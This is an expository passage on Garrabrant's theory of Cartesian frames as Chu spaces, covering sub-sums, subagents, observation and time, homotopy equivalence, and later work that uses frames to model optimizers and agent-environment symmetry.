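Sums have a similar problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice gets 2 if she and Bob both cooperate, 0 if only she cooperates, 3 if only she defects and 1 if both defect. If she commits herself to cooperating, her frame is the row (2 0), and if she commits herself to defecting, it is the row (3 1). The sum of these frames should be Alice's original frame, but it has two extra columns:

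| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies her | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob cannot see Alice's move, so the last two columns don't belong in this game. A sub-sum deletes columns but must leave each row equivalent to the frame it came from. Here that means all four numbers must still occur. Seven of the sixteen sets of columns qualify, including the first two columns alone, which give the original game.

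### Subagents

Garrabrant defines a subagent relation that covers both a football player who is part of a team and a person who has fewer options after promising not to do something. The frame 𝒜 is a subagent of ℬ if every morphism from 𝒜 to ⊥ factors through ℬ, meaning that it is the composite of a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ and a morphism from ℬ to ⊥.

An equivalent form, the covering definition, is easier to check. It requires that for every state x of 𝒜 there be a morphism (g, h) from 𝒜 to ℬ and a state y of ℬ with

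h(y) = x.

The proof of the equivalence uses the correspondence between morphisms from 𝒜 to ⊥ and states of 𝒜, and the same correspondence for ℬ. Composing (g, h) with the morphism for y gives the morphism for h(y). So the morphism for x factors through ℬ exactly when x = h(y) for some (g, h) and y.

Jack is a subagent of the team of Jack and Kate. With the eight original worlds, there are two morphisms from his frame to the team's frame, one for each way Kate can vote. In the morphism where Kate votes for the party, the backward function sends "Luke against" to the state of Jack's frame in which Kate votes for the party and Luke votes against it, and "Luke for" to the state in which they both vote for it. The other morphism's backward function maps to the two states in which Kate votes against the party. The team is not a subagent of Jack, because there is no morphism from its frame to his.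 Each row of the team's frame fixes Kate's vote, but every row of Jack's frame contains worlds that differ in her vote.

Being a subagent is a stricter condition than being weaker. The student who has a test tomorrow is a subagent of herself yesterday, when she could still arrange to copy the answers, because that extra option adds a row to the matrix and leaves all the states in place. But she is not a subagent of a student who knows that the teacher is demanding. There is a morphism from her frame to the informed student's, but none covers the state with a typical teacher, because the grade for studying in that state never occurs in the informed student's smaller matrix. An agent can be weaker because it has fewer options or because it faces more environments, and the subagent relation distinguishes the two.

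In category theory, a part of ℬ is a subobject, which is given by a monomorphism into ℬ. An arrow f is a monomorphism if f ∘ u = f ∘ v implies u = v. For Chu spaces, the monomorphisms are the morphisms that are injective on points and surjective on states. The domain of any such morphism is a subagent, because a single backward function covers all of the domain's states. But Jack is a subagent of the team without being a subobject, because his frame has four states and the team's has only two, so no backward function can be surjective. Subobjects therefore include promises but not members of teams, and describing a member takes several morphisms at once.

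A third definition makes the role of the team explicit. Let ℬ = (B, s, Y), and let Z be a frame whose worlds are the options in B, with points A and states T. If z(a, t) is the entry of Z at a and t, we can build a frame with points A, states T × Y and entries

s(z(a, t), y).

𝒜 is a subagent of ℬ exactly when it is equivalent to a frame of this form. The agent of 𝒜 plays a game whose outcome is the choice of ℬ's agent. For Jack, the states in T are Kate's votes, and the world of Z is what the team decides to do.

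The covering definition gives such a Z as follows. Let T be the set of morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ, and let z(a, (g, h)) = g(a). The column for (g, h) and y is then the column of h(y) in 𝒜, and by the covering definition every column of 𝒜 has this form. Conversely, given such a Z, each t in T gives a morphism from the new frame to ℬ that sends a to z(a, t) and y back to (t, y). Together these morphisms cover every state, and replacing the new frame by an equivalent one does not affect the relation.

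When applied to a sub-tensor, this shows that its two members are subagents of the team, though they need not be subagents of the full tensor. For example, suppose one agent is certain of rain and another of sunshine. Their tensor has no states, so no morphism into it can cover the state "rain".

Two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. Her frame has three rows, and its two columns are Bob's choices:

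| Alice | Bob prefers cake | Bob prefers pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which can choose cake or pie. If Alice promises not to delegate, her frame loses its third row, the row for delegating, and its two columns become equal. Her frame is then equivalent to the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. Garrabrant compares the third row to a mixed strategy, with Bob as the coin. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, and ⊤ is a subagent of every frame because it has no states to cover.

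### What an agent can observe, and when

The frame of the person with the umbrella has a row for every policy that depends on the weather. Garrabrant uses this pattern to define observation without adding any inputs to the matrix. A set S of worlds is observable in a frame if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a₂ that carries out "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". This means that a₂ must lead to the same world as a₀ in each state where a₂ leads to a world in S, and to the same world as a₁ in every other state.

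What an agent can observe depends on how much detail the description of the world includes. Suppose an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can give a fixed answer without calculating and stay cool, or it can test the number and become hot. Testing lets it follow any of four policies: always say "yes", always say "no", answer correctly, or answer incorrectly. If worlds include the temperature, the AI cannot observe whether the number is prime, because that would require an option that answers correctly and stays cool in both cases, and no such option exists. If worlds leave out the temperature, the AI has all four policies and can observe whether the number is prime.

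In the theory of Cartesian frames, an agent observes something only if acting on the observation leaves no further trace in the world. This requirement is reasonable for a coarse description, but it is strong when the worlds include the agent's own thoughts. With a more detailed description, the agent may no longer count as observing something it plainly observes.

Garrabrant uses the same definition to add time. Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second after seeing the first, and Yosef then chooses the third. Yosef has eight policies, because he has two choices for the first digit and four ways to make the third depend on the second. Zoe has four policies, because there are four ways to make the second digit depend on the first. Yosef's frame is therefore an 8 × 4 matrix. Zoe's digit is not observable in this frame, because Yosef cannot make the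 first digit depend on her choice.

We can represent Yosef after the first move by transferring the choice of the first digit to the environment. After collapse, the new frame has four columns, one for each possible pair of first two digits, and sixteen rows, one for each function from these pairs to the third digit. Zoe's digit is now observable. Yosef has more rows than before, but he has less control because he can no longer ensure that the number begins with 0.

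Garrabrant shows that this holds generally. We can represent a moment in time by dividing the worlds into groups that share the same history so far. As the groups become smaller, the agent never gains new sets of worlds it can ensure, and it never loses any it can observe. The later agent is also a subagent of the earlier one. Chu spaces over an arbitrary alphabet have no such account of time, although Pratt gave a different one over {0, 1} using schedules and automata.

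### Equivalence as homotopy

Garrabrant and colleagues express biextensional equivalence through morphisms as well as through collapsed matrices. Two morphisms (g, h) and (g′, h′) from 𝒜 to ℬ are homotopic if (g, h′) is also a morphism. The adjointness conditions for (g, h′) and (g′, h′) then give

s(g(a), y) = r(a, h′(y)) = s(g′(a), y)

for every a and y, so g(a) and g′(a) always have the same row. Conversely, if their rows always agree, (g, h′) is a morphism. Homotopic morphisms are therefore the ones that have equal rows in the matrix of 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ. The name comes from topology, where a homotopy deforms one function continuously into another, but no deformation takes place here.

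A homotopy equivalence consists of a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ and one from ℬ to 𝒜 whose two composites are homotopic to identities. For example, let M′ be M with a second copy of its first row. One morphism includes the two rows of M in M′, and another from M′ to M merges the copies. The composite on M is the identity. The composite on M′ sends the second copy to the first, and it is homotopic to the identity because those rows are equal.

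Two frames are homotopy equivalent exactly when their collapses are isomorphic. Every morphism sends equal rows to equal rows and equal columns to equal columns, so it gives a morphism between the collapses, and homotopic morphisms give the same one. A homotopy equivalence therefore gives two morphisms between the collapses whose composites are identities. For the converse, every frame has morphisms to and from its collapse. In each morphism, one function merges duplicates and the other chooses a representative of each class, which can require the axiom of choice for infinite frames. These two morphisms form a homotopy equivalence, so combining them with an isomorphism of collapses gives a homotopy equivalence between the original frames.

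The same argument connects frames with Barr's category chu(V, d), which keeps only objects without duplicates. If we treat homotopic morphisms between frames over W as equal, we get a category equivalent to chu(Set, W), because every frame is then isomorphic to its collapse and each morphism between collapses comes from a morphism between the original frames. Barr and Garrabrant therefore study essentially the same category, though Garrabrant allows duplicates and treats frames that differ only in them as equivalent.

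Barr has to merge equal rows after each tensor product to remain in the subcategory, but with frames we can leave the duplicates in place until the end of a calculation. This makes the team M ⊗ M easier to read, because it still has a separate row for each pair of choices, even though only two of the rows are distinct.

### Later work on frames

The clearest later application is *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), which introduces frames explicitly as Chu spaces. The paper uses frames to model an optimizer inside a world because they have advantages of both dualistic models, which separate the agent from the world, and embedded models, which make the agent part of it. A frame divides agent from environment, but only the two together determine a world. The paper needs only a matrix for its basic example, which has three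 actions, three environment states and nine worlds, and for Garrabrant's definitions of what an agent can ensure or prevent.

Generalised models, a formalism for comparing descriptions of the world, can add probabilities to a frame. They assign each triple (a, x, w) a weight, which is positive exactly when r(a, x) = w. If we forget the weights, we get the frame back. In the bear example, we could give each of the eight matrix entries a weight of 1/8. Merging worlds adds their weights, so the weights are compatible with p°.

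This method also assigns probabilities to the agent's own options, which fits badly with Garrabrant and colleagues' starting point that an agent "can freely choose from a set of available actions". In the version with convex sets, the agent chooses the probabilities of its options, and each state of the environment is a separate object, so the matrix need not contain a forecast of what the agent will do.

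Garrabrant regards uncertainty about logic as a harder problem. A frame begins with a set of possible worlds, including worlds that never become real. An agent that has not finished a calculation does not yet know which results are possible, so it cannot list these worlds correctly, and adding weights to the entries does not correct the list.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a similar symmetry between agent and environment in reinforcement learning, but derives it differently. An agent is a function that takes a history of actions and observations and returns a probability distribution over the next action. An environment takes such a history and returns a distribution over the next observation. Exchanging the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

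We can write this as a Chu space whose points are agents, whose states are environments, and whose entries are the distributions over their joint histories. The exchange then transposes the matrix and relabels the histories. But this model assumes the actions, observations and order of moves, while Garrabrant wanted to recover them from the matrix.
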